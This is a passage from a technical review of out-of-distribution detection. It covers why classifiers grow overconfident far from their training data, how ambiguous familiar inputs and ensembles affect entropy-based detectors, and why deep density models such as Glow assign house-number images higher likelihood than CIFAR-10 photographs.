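High confidence far from the data is not a property of all classifiers. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes its logits from the distances between the input and the training inputs x₁, ..., xₙ:

sₖ(x) = Σₗ cₖₗ exp(−γ ‖x − xₗ‖²)

Far from all training inputs, every exponential is close to zero, so all logits are too. Softmax then gives each class an almost equal probability.

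Hein and colleagues also worked out how far is far enough. Let K be the number of classes and r the distance to the nearest training input. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their coefficients cₖₗ, and let C be the largest of these sums. Every class probability is within ε of 1/K if

r² ≥ (1/γ) log[C / log(1 + Kε)]

With ten classes, γ = 1, C = 100 and ε = 0.01, a distance of 2.64 is sufficient. Raising C to 10,000 increases this to only 3.40.

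Entropy in an RBF network therefore measures distance once the input is far enough away, but it doesn't separate unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones. Mukhoti and colleagues describe this problem in DUQ, a detector with an RBF output layer that measures how far an input's features are from a central point for each class. An ambiguous input's features lie between two of these points, so they are far from both, just as an unfamiliar input's features are.

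Ordinary networks can also be changed by adding layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in a layer so that they have the same average and spread for every input. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) note in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that the theorem's conclusion does not hold for networks with this operation. Later layers receive numbers of limited size, however distant the input, which limits the logit gaps. Batch normalisation, which rescales using averages from the training data, sets no such limit. Layer normalisation prevents confidence from getting arbitrarily close to 1, but confidence can still be high. With two classes, a limit of 10 on the logit gap still allows a probability of 99.995%.

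Rashid and colleagues add a "none of these" class whose logit is a positively weighted sum of the squared features. If an input moves far enough out to double its features, the ordinary logits roughly double, but the new logit roughly quadruples. They prove that when the rest of the network is a ReLU network, the new logit eventually becomes the largest as inputs move out in almost any direction. The squared features matter, since networks trained with outliers but without such a class still became confident on inputs far enough away.

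### What changes when pixel values are bounded

Pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1, so a ray from the origin soon leaves the set of possible images, and the theorem does not directly apply to images.

Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor and recorded the smallest factor at which the network was 99.9% confident. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled images were invalid because some pixel values were above 1. But when they moved these images back into the permitted range, standard networks were still more than 95% confident on at least about 99% of them.

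Ordinary noise was less of a problem. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 83% on blurred noise images and 95% on familiar photographs, giving MSP an AUROC of 82.7%. The AUROC on MNIST was 99.8%. Hein and colleagues then changed every pixel of each noise image by at most 0.3, searching for the version with the highest confidence. The images still looked like noise, but the AUROC fell to 3.5% or less on all four datasets they tried. Almost any noise image therefore has valid images close to it on which the network is wrongly confident, although random noise rarely produces them. This is compatible with Pearce and colleagues' finding that softmax confidence usually does better than chance on unfamiliar images.

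Unfamiliar photographs can also produce high confidence without any search. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It confidently classified the dogs as trucks, with almost the same distribution of confidence as on real trucks, so no confidence threshold could reliably separate the two. The network had learned only the features that distinguish trucks from cars, and dogs apparently resemble trucks on those features.

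They found the same in larger networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One of their unfamiliar classes was "Striped", from a collection of textures. MSP and three related scores (entropy, the largest logit and the energy score) performed about as well as random guessing on it. A ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, assigned very high confidence to many of the striped images.

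### How ambiguous familiar inputs raise the threshold

An entropy-based detector can also miss unfamiliar inputs because some familiar inputs are ambiguous. These have the highest entropy of the familiar inputs, so they are the first to cause false alarms. If users tolerate false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs, but more than 5% are ambiguous, the detector has to accept some of the ambiguous ones, and it then also accepts unfamiliar inputs with the same entropy.

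Suppose clear familiar inputs have an entropy of almost zero, while ambiguous familiar inputs and unfamiliar inputs both have entropies evenly spread between 0 and 0.6. The table shows what happens as the share of ambiguous inputs grows.

| Ambiguous share of familiar inputs | Threshold for 5% false alarms | Unfamiliar inputs missed (FPR95) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | just above 0 | almost none | 97.5% |
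| 10% | 0.30 | 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 0.45 | 75% | 90% |
| 50% | 0.54 | 90% | 75% |

The unfamiliar inputs and their entropies are the same in every row. AUROC falls slowly because it averages over all familiar inputs, most of which are still clear. The miss rate rises much faster because it depends only on the familiar inputs with the highest entropy. With 10% ambiguous inputs, the detector misses half of the unfamiliar inputs even though its AUROC is 95%.

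This problem is hard to see in most benchmarks. *A Noisy Elephant in the Room* (Humblot Renaux, 2024) observes that the most popular sets of familiar images, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, are carefully curated and reliably labelled. In practice, annotators mislabel images through inattention, wrong clicks and limited expertise, and some images are ambiguous even to the most careful annotator.

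### Dirty-MNIST

Kirsch, Mukhoti and colleagues (2021) introduced the Dirty-MNIST dataset in *On Pitfalls in OoD Detection* to show the effect of ambiguity. Half of it is ordinary MNIST, and the rest is artificial digits that could be read as more than one number.

Mukhoti and colleagues made these digits with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and turns codes back into images. They encoded two real digits, mixed the codes, and decoded the result to get an image somewhere between the two. Each image then received several labels, drawn at random according to the probabilities that existing digit classifiers assigned to it. They filtered out images that looked like neither digit by checking how much the classifiers' predictions differed. The dataset has 120,000 training images and 20,000 test images.

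They trained three networks on it and used pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset as unfamiliar inputs. Softmax entropy had an AUROC of between 83% and 84% for all three networks, and the entropy of the clothing overlapped heavily with that of the ambiguous digits. Feature density in one of the networks had an AUROC of 99.9%, so the clothing isn't hard to detect by other means.

For comparison, a network that Hein and colleagues trained on clean MNIST had an AUROC of 97.2% against the same clothing, using MSP. Mukhoti and colleagues' network reached 84.2%. Both were small convolutional networks of the LeNet type. The ambiguous digits probably explain most of the difference. Besides raising the threshold, they may have changed the network's predictions on clothing, because they were also in the training set.

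Kirsch and colleagues conclude that practitioners should not use entropy for OOD detection. This goes further than the evidence from Dirty-MNIST, because half of its images are ambiguous by design. The example in the table suggests that the harm to detection depends heavily on the share of ambiguous inputs, which practitioners would have to estimate in their own data.

### Ambiguity in ImageNet

ImageNet gives each photograph one label, but many photographs show objects from several ImageNet classes, such as a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor on a desk. In an earlier study, people had listed all the labels that apply to each image. Li and colleagues used these annotations to find the photographs with more than one label, then measured the uncertainty of five networks on them.

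On average, predictive entropy was much higher on familiar photographs with several labels than on other familiar photographs. When Li and colleagues used only photographs with several labels as familiar inputs, and photographs of new classes from a larger version of ImageNet as unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only about 60%. One of the networks was pre-trained on an internet-scale collection of images, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

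This test is deliberately limited to the hardest familiar images. AUROC on the full dataset is a weighted average of the values for images with one label and images with several. For example, if a fifth of the images had several labels and an AUROC of 60%, and the rest had an AUROC of 80%, the overall AUROC would be 76%. The images with several labels would lower AUROC only modestly, but they would worsen FPR95 more.

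### How many unfamiliar inputs get through

FPR95 reflects both problems because it measures how many unfamiliar inputs are confident enough to pass a threshold that ambiguous familiar inputs help to set. Li and colleagues measured it for 14 ImageNet networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, on three sets of unfamiliar images. The average miss rate was 66.5% with MSP and above 60% with each of the three related scores.

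MSP missed more of the unfamiliar images when they more closely resembled ImageNet. Averaged over the networks, it missed nearly three quarters of the images from new classes in the larger ImageNet and about 60% of the textures. Scale helped, but the largest network still missed 56% of the new-class images and 48% of the textures.

Vision transformers use layer normalisation, which limits the gaps between their logits, so Hein and colleagues' theorem does not explain their misses. Even with this limit, a network can evidently be as confident about an unfamiliar photograph as about a familiar one.

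Li and colleagues attribute these misses to low uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. That's true by definition at a fixed threshold, but it doesn't show how much of the miss rate comes from confident extrapolation and how much from a high threshold. Repeating the measurement without the photographs that have several labels would help separate the two.

Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model trained to classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Its training data, the Multi-NLI dataset, come from many genres, and it was 96.3% accurate on familiar test data. For unfamiliar data, they used SNLI, which consists of sentences from image captions, and QNLI, which pairs questions with text from Wikipedia.

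On SNLI, the same four scores had miss rates (FPR95) of 95% to 96%. Random scores would have a miss rate of 95%, because they would accept the same share of every dataset, so the four scores contained practically no information about whether a pair of sentences was familiar. On QNLI, the miss rates were 83% to 88% in the detailed results but above 92% in the paper's main text.

High confidence is easier to justify on SNLI than on QNLI, which changes the task itself. SNLI changes only the style of the text and keeps the same three labels as the training data, so the correct answer is still available, and a model that handles captions well should be confident on them.

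### Do ensembles separate the two kinds of uncertainty?

People often attribute these failures to using a single network. Where there are no training data, a network's confidence depends on chance in its training, so another network might be equally confident in a different class. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Bayesian methods are similar but use a probability distribution over possible network weights, called the posterior once it accounts for the training data.

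Let p₁, ..., p_M be the class probabilities that M networks predict for one input, and let p̄ be their average. The entropy of p̄, called the predictive entropy of the ensemble, splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

The first part is the expected entropy, the average of the individual networks' entropies. The second, I, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of network. It is zero if all networks give the same probabilities and grows as they disagree more. Researchers usually use the expected entropy to measure aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty.

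In an example with two networks and two classes, both networks predict probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 on an ambiguous input. On an unfamiliar input, one predicts 0.99 and 0.01, and the other predicts 0.01 and 0.99. The average prediction is 0.5 and 0.5 for both inputs, so their predictive entropy is the same, 0.69. The ambiguous input has an expected entropy of 0.69 and a mutual information of 0, while the unfamiliar input has an expected entropy of 0.06 and a mutual information of 0.64. Averaging the predictions makes the unfamiliar input look uncertain, but only the mutual information distinguishes it from the ambiguous one.

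In Proposition 5.2, Mukhoti and colleagues show what this implies for a single network. Suppose the predictive entropies of two inputs under the ensemble differ by at most ε, and the first input's mutual information is higher by more than δ. Then at least one network in the ensemble gives the first input a lower softmax entropy than the second, by more than δ − ε. This follows because predictive entropy is the sum of mutual information and the average softmax entropy of the networks. If the first input has more mutual information but about the same total, its average softmax entropy must be lower, which requires at least one network to give it a lower softmax entropy.

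In a typical application, the first input is unfamiliar and the second is familiar but ambiguous. Someone who has trained only one network cannot know whether it is one of those that wrongly give the ambiguous input higher entropy than the unfamiliar one. The better an ensemble's mutual information detects unfamiliar inputs, the less reason there is to trust a single network's entropy.

However, the proposition applies only when the two inputs have similar predictive entropy, so an unfamiliar input on which the ensemble disagrees can only be paired with an ambiguous familiar input. The proposition therefore gives no reason to expect errors on a dataset where nearly all familiar inputs are clear.

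Mukhoti and colleagues illustrate why predictive entropy misses unfamiliar inputs using five networks trained on inputs along a line, with labels 0 and 1. The label is ambiguous for inputs around −4 and 4, and the unfamiliar inputs lie between −2 and 2. All five networks have high softmax entropy at the ambiguous inputs. At the unfamiliar inputs, their predictions disagree, and each network's entropy can be anywhere from low to high. The ensemble's predictive entropy is high for both kinds of input, while its mutual information is high only for the unfamiliar ones.

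### How much ensembles improve detection

The benefit is smaller on real images than in this example. The table shows AUROC values from Mukhoti and colleagues, who used ensembles of five networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and of three for ImageNet. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet contain small photographs in 100 and 200 classes, respectively, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | One network, entropy | Ensemble, predictive entropy | Ensemble, mutual information |
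|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.4% | 97.7% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.4% | 92.1% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 88.4% | 90.1% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 77.4% | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 50.7% | 51.2% | 55.5% |

For CIFAR-10, the ensembles gain two to three percentage points. On ImageNet-O, all three scores are close to chance, partly because the dataset was deliberately built from images on which an existing network was wrongly confident.

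Mutual information is not consistently better than predictive entropy here. Mukhoti and colleagues explain that if aleatoric uncertainty is low for nearly all familiar inputs, as in curated datasets, high predictive entropy almost always indicates epistemic uncertainty, so separating the two kinds of uncertainty helps little.

The separation matters more when many inputs are ambiguous. In another experiment, Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits and repeatedly added the five most uncertain images from a pool of 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. When they measured uncertainty by softmax entropy, the network's accuracy never got above about 50%, presumably because they kept adding ambiguous images. Accuracy reached 70% with 240 labelled images when they used feature density instead. An ensemble did much better with mutual information than with predictive entropy.

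In *probly* (2026), a more recent comparison of uncertainty methods, deep ensembles clearly outperformed a single network at detecting far-OOD images when ImageNet was the familiar data. Evidential models, which try to get the same information from a single network by predicting a distribution over class probabilities, were among the worst methods.

### When the networks agree

An ensemble only helps if its networks disagree on unfamiliar inputs. If they are ReLU networks, Hein and colleagues' theorem applies to each one, so far out along a typical ray, each network gives one class a probability close to 1. The ensemble's average probability for a class is then close to the fraction of networks that predict it. If four out of five networks predict the same class, the ensemble gives it a probability of about 80%, with an entropy of about 0.50. If all five agree, the entropy and the mutual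 information both tend to zero, and the ensemble misses the input just as a single network would.

Mukhoti and colleagues found this kind of agreement on Two Moons, a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. An ensemble of three networks was uncertain along the decision boundary and confident everywhere else, however far from the data. They attribute this to the dataset's simplicity, which leads all the networks to generalise in the same way. Rashid and colleagues note that Bayesian neural networks can reduce overconfidence far from the data, but do not guarantee that the remaining confidence is as low as it should be.

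### Does epistemic uncertainty disappear with more data?

Li and colleagues have a more basic objection to using epistemic uncertainty as a sign of unfamiliarity. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about which model is correct, and it shrinks as familiar data accumulate. With unlimited familiar data, a Bayesian model would be certain of its weights, and its epistemic uncertainty would be zero for every input, even though some inputs would still be unfamiliar.

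One test of this used features from a network trained on ImageNet and added a Bayesian final layer to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, the range of plausible weights narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a network without Bayesian weights.

A fall in epistemic uncertainty does not necessarily harm detection. Mukhoti and colleagues found that the average mutual information of an ensemble on CIFAR-10 test images fell from 0.46 to 0.05 as the training set grew from 10% of the data to all of it. These were familiar images, to which a detector should assign low uncertainty. AUROC falls only if uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs also drops, by enough that more of them rank below familiar ones. Li and colleagues' experiment is more persuasive than their argument about unlimited data because the experiment measured detection directly.

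Their argument also assumes that familiar data eventually determine all the weights. Suppose a classifier has two inputs and a logit gap of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is zero in every training example, like the constant feature in the haystack problem. With more such examples, the model will learn that w₁ is, say, 2, but nothing about w₂. If it began with a standard Gaussian distribution over w₂, it will still have one after a billion examples. For the familiar input (1, 0), the gap is always 2. For the unfamiliar input (1, 5), the gap has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 5, so about a third of the plausible models choose the other class. Epistemic uncertainty at (1, 5) therefore stays high however much familiar data the model sees. In the terms of *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, only a change of source could remove it.

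But this helps only with unfamiliar inputs that differ from the familiar data in a way the data never constrained. It doesn't help with the new class at (8, 0) in the Gaussian example. In a Bayesian version of that classifier, enough familiar data would determine the slope of the log-odds almost exactly, so all plausible models would assign an input at (8, 0) to the right-hand class. Li and colleagues' objection is correct in this case.

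*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) still takes the textbook view that epistemic uncertainty should be low inside the training set and high outside it, and calls model uncertainty the premier method for OOD detection. For classification, however, it suggests scoring inputs by maximum class probability or entropy, and neither score separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) discusses Li and colleagues' critique but defends mutual information on practical grounds. In its comparison of three measures of epistemic uncertainty, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, mutual information detects unfamiliar images best, though the paper cautions that this may depend on the type of shift and the set-up. Like the *probly* result, this one comes from comparing methods on the same familiar dataset, so it doesn't address the claim that the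 advantage shrinks as familiar data accumulate.

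## Why can unfamiliar inputs receive high density?

When researchers estimated density directly over pixels, entire datasets of unfamiliar images had higher density than the familiar ones. This is surprising because a density-based detector doesn't depend on how a classifier extrapolates, so it might be expected to catch the unfamiliar images that a classifier labels with confidence.

### House numbers in a model of animals and vehicles

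In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the network Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains images from ten classes of animals and vehicles. They then used it to compute the density of SVHN images, which show house numbers.

Glow is a normalizing flow. It turns an image x into a list of equally many numbers, f(x), using a function f that has an inverse. Training adjusts f so that these lists look like samples from a standard Gaussian. The density of an image is then

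log p(x) = log g(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

where g is the standard Gaussian density and J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f at x. The determinant measures how much f stretches space around x. Stretching raises the density because points that fill a standard Gaussian after stretching must have been packed closely before it. For example, if one-dimensional data have a standard deviation of 0.1, f multiplies them by 10, and their density is 10 times as high as that of a standard Gaussian.

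Papers usually report density in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values in the image. Fewer bits mean higher density. The table gives the averages for this pair of datasets and for the pair of FashionMNIST (clothing) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Bits for familiar test images | Bits for unfamiliar images | Bits for the same unfamiliar images if Glow is trained on their dataset |
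|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 3.464 | 2.389 | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 | 1.262 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits. A typical house-number image therefore has about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a typical familiar photograph.

The effect is not symmetric, since a Glow model trained on SVHN does not give CIFAR-10 images higher density than SVHN images. Nalisnick and colleagues also found the effect in PixelCNN and variational autoencoders. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference, and SVHN images had higher density at every stage of training on CIFAR-10, so stopping early would not have helped. Images of a single colour had the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

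Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected that the determinant term caused SVHN's higher density. The Gaussian term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as it should be, but the determinant term was much higher. They then trained a version of Glow in which the determinant is the same for every image, and SVHN still had the higher density. For this version, they approximated the log-density by a quadratic function around the average image, which is similar in the two datasets. The approximation predicts higher density for the dataset with the smaller pixel variance, and SVHN's variance is smaller in all three colour channels. They concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Fading images towards grey, which reduces their variance, raised their density, as this account predicts.

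### The entropy of a dataset

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* gives a more general explanation. Let Q be the distribution of the incoming data, with density q, and let p be the model's density. The average log-density over Q splits into two parts:

E[log p(x)] = −E[log (q(x) / p(x))] + E[log q(x)] = −KL(Q‖P) − H(Q)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly the model fits the incoming data, and it is zero if the two distributions are the same. H(Q) is the entropy of the incoming data, which measures how widely they spread. If the model is good, unfamiliar data have a larger KL divergence than familiar data, which lowers their average density. But if their entropy is lower by an even larger amount, their average density is still higher.

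Unfamiliar inputs can receive high density even in two dimensions with an exact density model. For example, familiar inputs might follow a standard Gaussian, while unfamiliar inputs follow a Gaussian with the same centre and a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Incoming data | KL divergence | Entropy | Average log-density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, standard deviation 1 | 0 | 2.84 | −2.84 |
| Unfamiliar, standard deviation 0.1 | 3.62 | −1.77 | −1.85 |

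(The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative because densities can exceed 1.) The density falls with distance from the centre, so the detector ranks an unfamiliar input as more unfamiliar than a familiar one only if it is further from the centre. Half the squared distance follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 for familiar inputs and mean 0.01 for unfamiliar ones. The AUROC is therefore 0.01 / (1 + 0.01), or about 1%. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, use a one-dimensional version of this example to argue that the result for house numbers is not a paradox and is not specific to deep learning.

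The Glow figures give a rough estimate of both the entropy and the KL divergence for real images. A model's bits per dimension on the kind of data it was trained on are an upper bound on the entropy of those data, and a close one if the model fits well. If both Glow models fit well, the entropy is about 2.06 bits per dimension for SVHN and 3.46 for CIFAR-10. The KL divergence of SVHN from the CIFAR-10 model is then about 2.39 − 2.06 = 0.33 bits per dimension. This is much smaller than the entropy difference of 1.4 bits, so the CIFAR-10 model assigns higher density to SVHN than to CIFAR-10.

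The entropy of a dataset describes a whole distribution of inputs and involves no labels. It differs from the predictive entropy in the earlier sections, which is computed for a single input from a classifier's label probabilities. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 might have high or low predictive entropy on the house numbers in SVHN, regardless of SVHN's entropy as a dataset.

### What a little noise does

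Two groups tested these explanations by adding faint noise to the house numbers. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, used Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. As they raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0.001 to 0.02, the AUROC of plain density rose steadily from very low values and was close to 100% above about 0.01.

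Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, found that adding noise with a standard deviation of about 0.006, for pixel values from 0 to 1, was enough to push SVHN's density below CIFAR-10's. (They give 0.0064 as the variance of the noise, but the pixel variances they report fit only if it is the standard deviation.) The noise raised SVHN's pixel variance from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. Pixel variance therefore can't explain why SVHN had the higher density before the noise was added.

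Entropy can explain why a little noise makes the density of smooth unfamiliar images fall below that of familiar ones, because entropy is sensitive to directions in which images hardly vary. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the difference between them is one such direction. Suppose this difference, scaled so that added noise has the same standard deviation in it as in a single pixel, has a standard deviation of 0.005 in familiar photographs and 0.001 in smoother unfamiliar ones. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.0064 to the unfamiliar images raises their 0.001 to 0.0065. If the model's density for the difference is a Gaussian that exactly matches the familiar photographs, the average exponent is −0.5 for familiar images, −0.02 for clean unfamiliar images and −0.84 for noisy unfamiliar images. The noise therefore moves the unfamiliar images from a higher average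 log-density than the familiar ones to a lower one. The variance of each pixel hardly changes, because nearly all of it comes from brightness that neighbouring pixels share.

In this example, the noise also makes the unfamiliar images more like the familiar ones, as their KL divergence falls from 1.13 to 0.08. Their density still drops because their entropy rises by 1.87. Whether the same happens in Glow is unknown, since neither group measured KL divergence and entropy separately, and entropy is hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review, also attributes the failure of flows to low-variance directions that dominate the likelihood.

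### Typicality

An input can have high density and still almost never occur, because the probability of a region is its density multiplied by its volume. In high-dimensional spaces, differences in volume can outweigh differences in density. So a model trained on CIFAR-10 can assign high density to house numbers even though it never seems to generate any. Their absence from its samples is partly why people find their high density surprising.

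In a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, a sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 100 squared coordinates, each 1 on average. The squared distance is therefore around 100, and the distance is almost always between 8 and 12. The density is highest at the centre, where it is e⁵⁰ times its value at distance 10. Even at distance 5, it is about 2 × 10¹⁶ times as high as at distance 10. But a ball of radius 5 has only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, of the volume of a ball of radius 10, so the chance of a sample landing within distance 5 is less than one in ten trillion.

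A sample is typical if its log-density is close to the average for the distribution. The centre is not typical, because its log-density is far above that average. A typicality test therefore flags inputs whose log-density is either unusually high or unusually low.

In the plane example, scoring each input by how far its log-density is from the familiar average raises the AUROC from 1% to 85%. But with a threshold that allows 5% false alarms, this test still misses practically all of the unfamiliar inputs, because their log-density is only about 1 above the familiar average, while 5% of familiar inputs are at least 2 below it. In 100 dimensions, the test would catch all of the unfamiliar inputs, since their log-density would be about seven standard deviations above the familiar average.

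*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier test that compares the average log-density of a batch of inputs with the average on the training data. The test assumes that the inputs in a batch are either all familiar or all unfamiliar, and it gets noticeably worse as the batch shrinks to one. The paper's own method works on single inputs. It computes several statistics for each training image, such as the log-density and its components, estimates how often each value occurs, and flags inputs with rare values. On the dataset pairs where plain density fails, it outperformed other detectors that use neither labels nor unfamiliar examples.

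However, whether a point looks typical depends on the statistic. Li and colleagues point out that the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian is highly atypical when judged by distance from the centre, but perfectly typical when judged by the average of its coordinates, which is zero. The reverse can also happen. In 100 dimensions, a point whose coordinates are all 1 is at a typical distance of 10, but its coordinates average 1, while for familiar samples this average has a standard deviation of only 0.1 around zero. Using several statistics makes such a miss less likely, but someone still has to choose them.

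A test based on log-density alone can also miss data that are very different from the familiar data. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* notes that unfamiliar data may have a higher KL divergence and a lower entropy whose effects cancel, so their log-density looks typical.

### Changing the coordinates

In *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*, Le Lan and Dinh object to density scores altogether. The same input can be written in different ways without losing information. For example, a point on a plane has horizontal and vertical coordinates, but one can also describe it by its distance from the centre and an angle. If an invertible function f converts one description into the other, the density in the new coordinates is

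p(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|

Density falls where f spreads points out and rises where f pushes them together. Unless the Jacobian determinant of f is the same everywhere, this can change how inputs rank by density.

The plane example shows how much this matters. In terms of distance r and angle, the standard Gaussian has the density

r exp(−r²/2) / 2π

which is close to zero near the centre, not at its highest. The unfamiliar cluster now has low density. The AUROC of the exact density rises from 1% to about 94%, although the inputs, the distributions and the method are the same as before.

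Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of inputs by density. For any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there is an invertible function that changes only one coordinate and makes the density in the new coordinates equal to that score. Even if the data must have the same distribution before and after the change, an invertible function in two or more dimensions can swap the densities of any chosen familiar point and any chosen unfamiliar one. It twists a small region so that the two points change places. Both results assume that the density is positive everywhere.

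The usual image formats are somewhat arbitrary. In one of Le Lan and Dinh's examples, an image is almost entirely black, with about one white pixel in a thousand. The black pixels are a thousand times as common as the white ones, but they spread over a range of colours a thousand times as large, so black and white have the same density. A density-based detector therefore flags neither, but it does flag a rare dark grey that a viewer can hardly tell from black.

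Predictive entropy doesn't have this problem. Changing coordinates divides the joint density of input and label, p(x, y), by the same determinant as the density of the input, p(x). The determinant cancels in their ratio, so

p(y | f(x)) = p(y | x)

and the entropy of the exact class probabilities is the same in all coordinates. (A network trained on the new coordinates might still learn different probabilities.) This doesn't make predictive entropy a better detector. It merely ranks inputs by ambiguity in every coordinate system.

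When the average log-density is split into KL divergence and entropy, the entropy term, which favours house numbers, is also the only one that depends on how the images are represented. KL divergence averages the log-ratio of two densities, so the determinant cancels there as well, but entropy contains only one density, so the determinant remains.

### Is estimation error to blame?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute these failures to the models rather than to the use of density. They consider it reasonable to assume that even infinitely many samples from the CIFAR-10 distribution would include no house numbers. The true density of house numbers would then be zero, and an exact density model would detect them all. This would hold in any coordinates, because changing coordinates divides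 the density by a determinant, which leaves a density of zero unchanged.

Even a small error could explain the observations, as Zhang and colleagues show with a numerical example. Suppose there are a million familiar images, all equally likely, and 10,000 unfamiliar ones that should have zero probability. A model wrongly assigns 1% of the probability to the unfamiliar images, spread evenly. Each unfamiliar image then has a probability of 0.01 / 10,000, or 10⁻⁶, while each familiar one has 0.99 × 10⁻⁶. The AUROC is 0% because every unfamiliar image has a higher probability than every familiar one. Yet 99% of the images that the model generates are familiar, and the average log-probability of familiar images falls by only about 0.01, from −13.82 to −13.83. With 100 unfamiliar images, misassigning just 0.01% of the probability also gives an AUROC of 0%.

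The error can be this small only because there are far fewer unfamiliar images than familiar ones. This is a difference in entropy, since the entropy of a uniform distribution is the logarithm of the number of possibilities. Zhang and colleagues find such a difference plausible for real datasets, as there are many more ways to fill an image with texture than to make it smooth. Their account therefore gives the same reason as the entropy account for why small errors favour house numbers, but the two differ on whether an exact model would have the problem too. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* concedes that poor fit may be part of the explanation. If the two datasets had no possible images in common, a perfect model would give the unfamiliar ones zero density and the KL divergence would be infinite, but the observed densities are nowhere near zero.

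Zhang and colleagues also criticise the typicality account. If house numbers really had high density under the CIFAR-10 distribution, some images could come from either dataset, and no detector could separate the two perfectly. They also consider the set of typical inputs arbitrary. In 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, a sequence of 100 heads is not typical, but it is 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one such 75-head sequence in the typical set with the all-heads sequence keeps the set the same size and makes it slightly more probable. In their view, typicality tests work because real models wrongly give some unfamiliar images extremely high densities, which the tests flag as abnormal.

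The main question is whether the two datasets overlap, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test this. Le Lan and Dinh reply, correctly, that even the slightest Gaussian noise makes the density positive everywhere, but a positive density can still be very low. Suppose a house number differs from the nearest CIFAR-10 image by 0.2 in every pixel value, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. The Gaussian factor for reaching the house number is then about e^(−614,000). An exact density over pixels would still be far lower for it than for familiar photographs, so noise alone is weak support for the view that house numbers have high true density.

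### Can a worse model detect better?

Other unfamiliar inputs come from distributions that clearly overlap with the training distribution, and for these even an exact density can be a poor detector. In Li and colleagues' example of two overlapping Gaussians, a badly wrong model detects unfamiliar inputs better than the exact density does.

Zhang and colleagues produced a similar case with images. They generated 40,000 images from an existing Glow model and treated that model's density as the true one. They then trained a second, smaller Glow model on the images for only 50 epochs (passes through the data). The second model fitted the images worse than the first, at 3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45, but detected celebrity faces slightly better, with an AUROC of 98% compared with 96%. Zhang and colleagues regard this as an odd consequence of allowing overlap. It could also mean that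 estimation error isn't the only possible problem, since removing all of it would have made detection worse.

Better fit doesn't reliably improve detection in practice, either. Li and colleagues trained flows of various sizes on CelebA and used CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. The flows with the poorest fit detected badly, but beyond a certain point, AUROC fell as the fit improved. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained flows mostly outperform fully trained ones at OOD detection, especially when the unfamiliar images show very different things from the familiar ones. These results are compatible with Zhang and colleagues' numerical example, which shows that fit to familiar data reveals very little about errors elsewhere, but they suggest that the usual way of improving density models will not fix detection.

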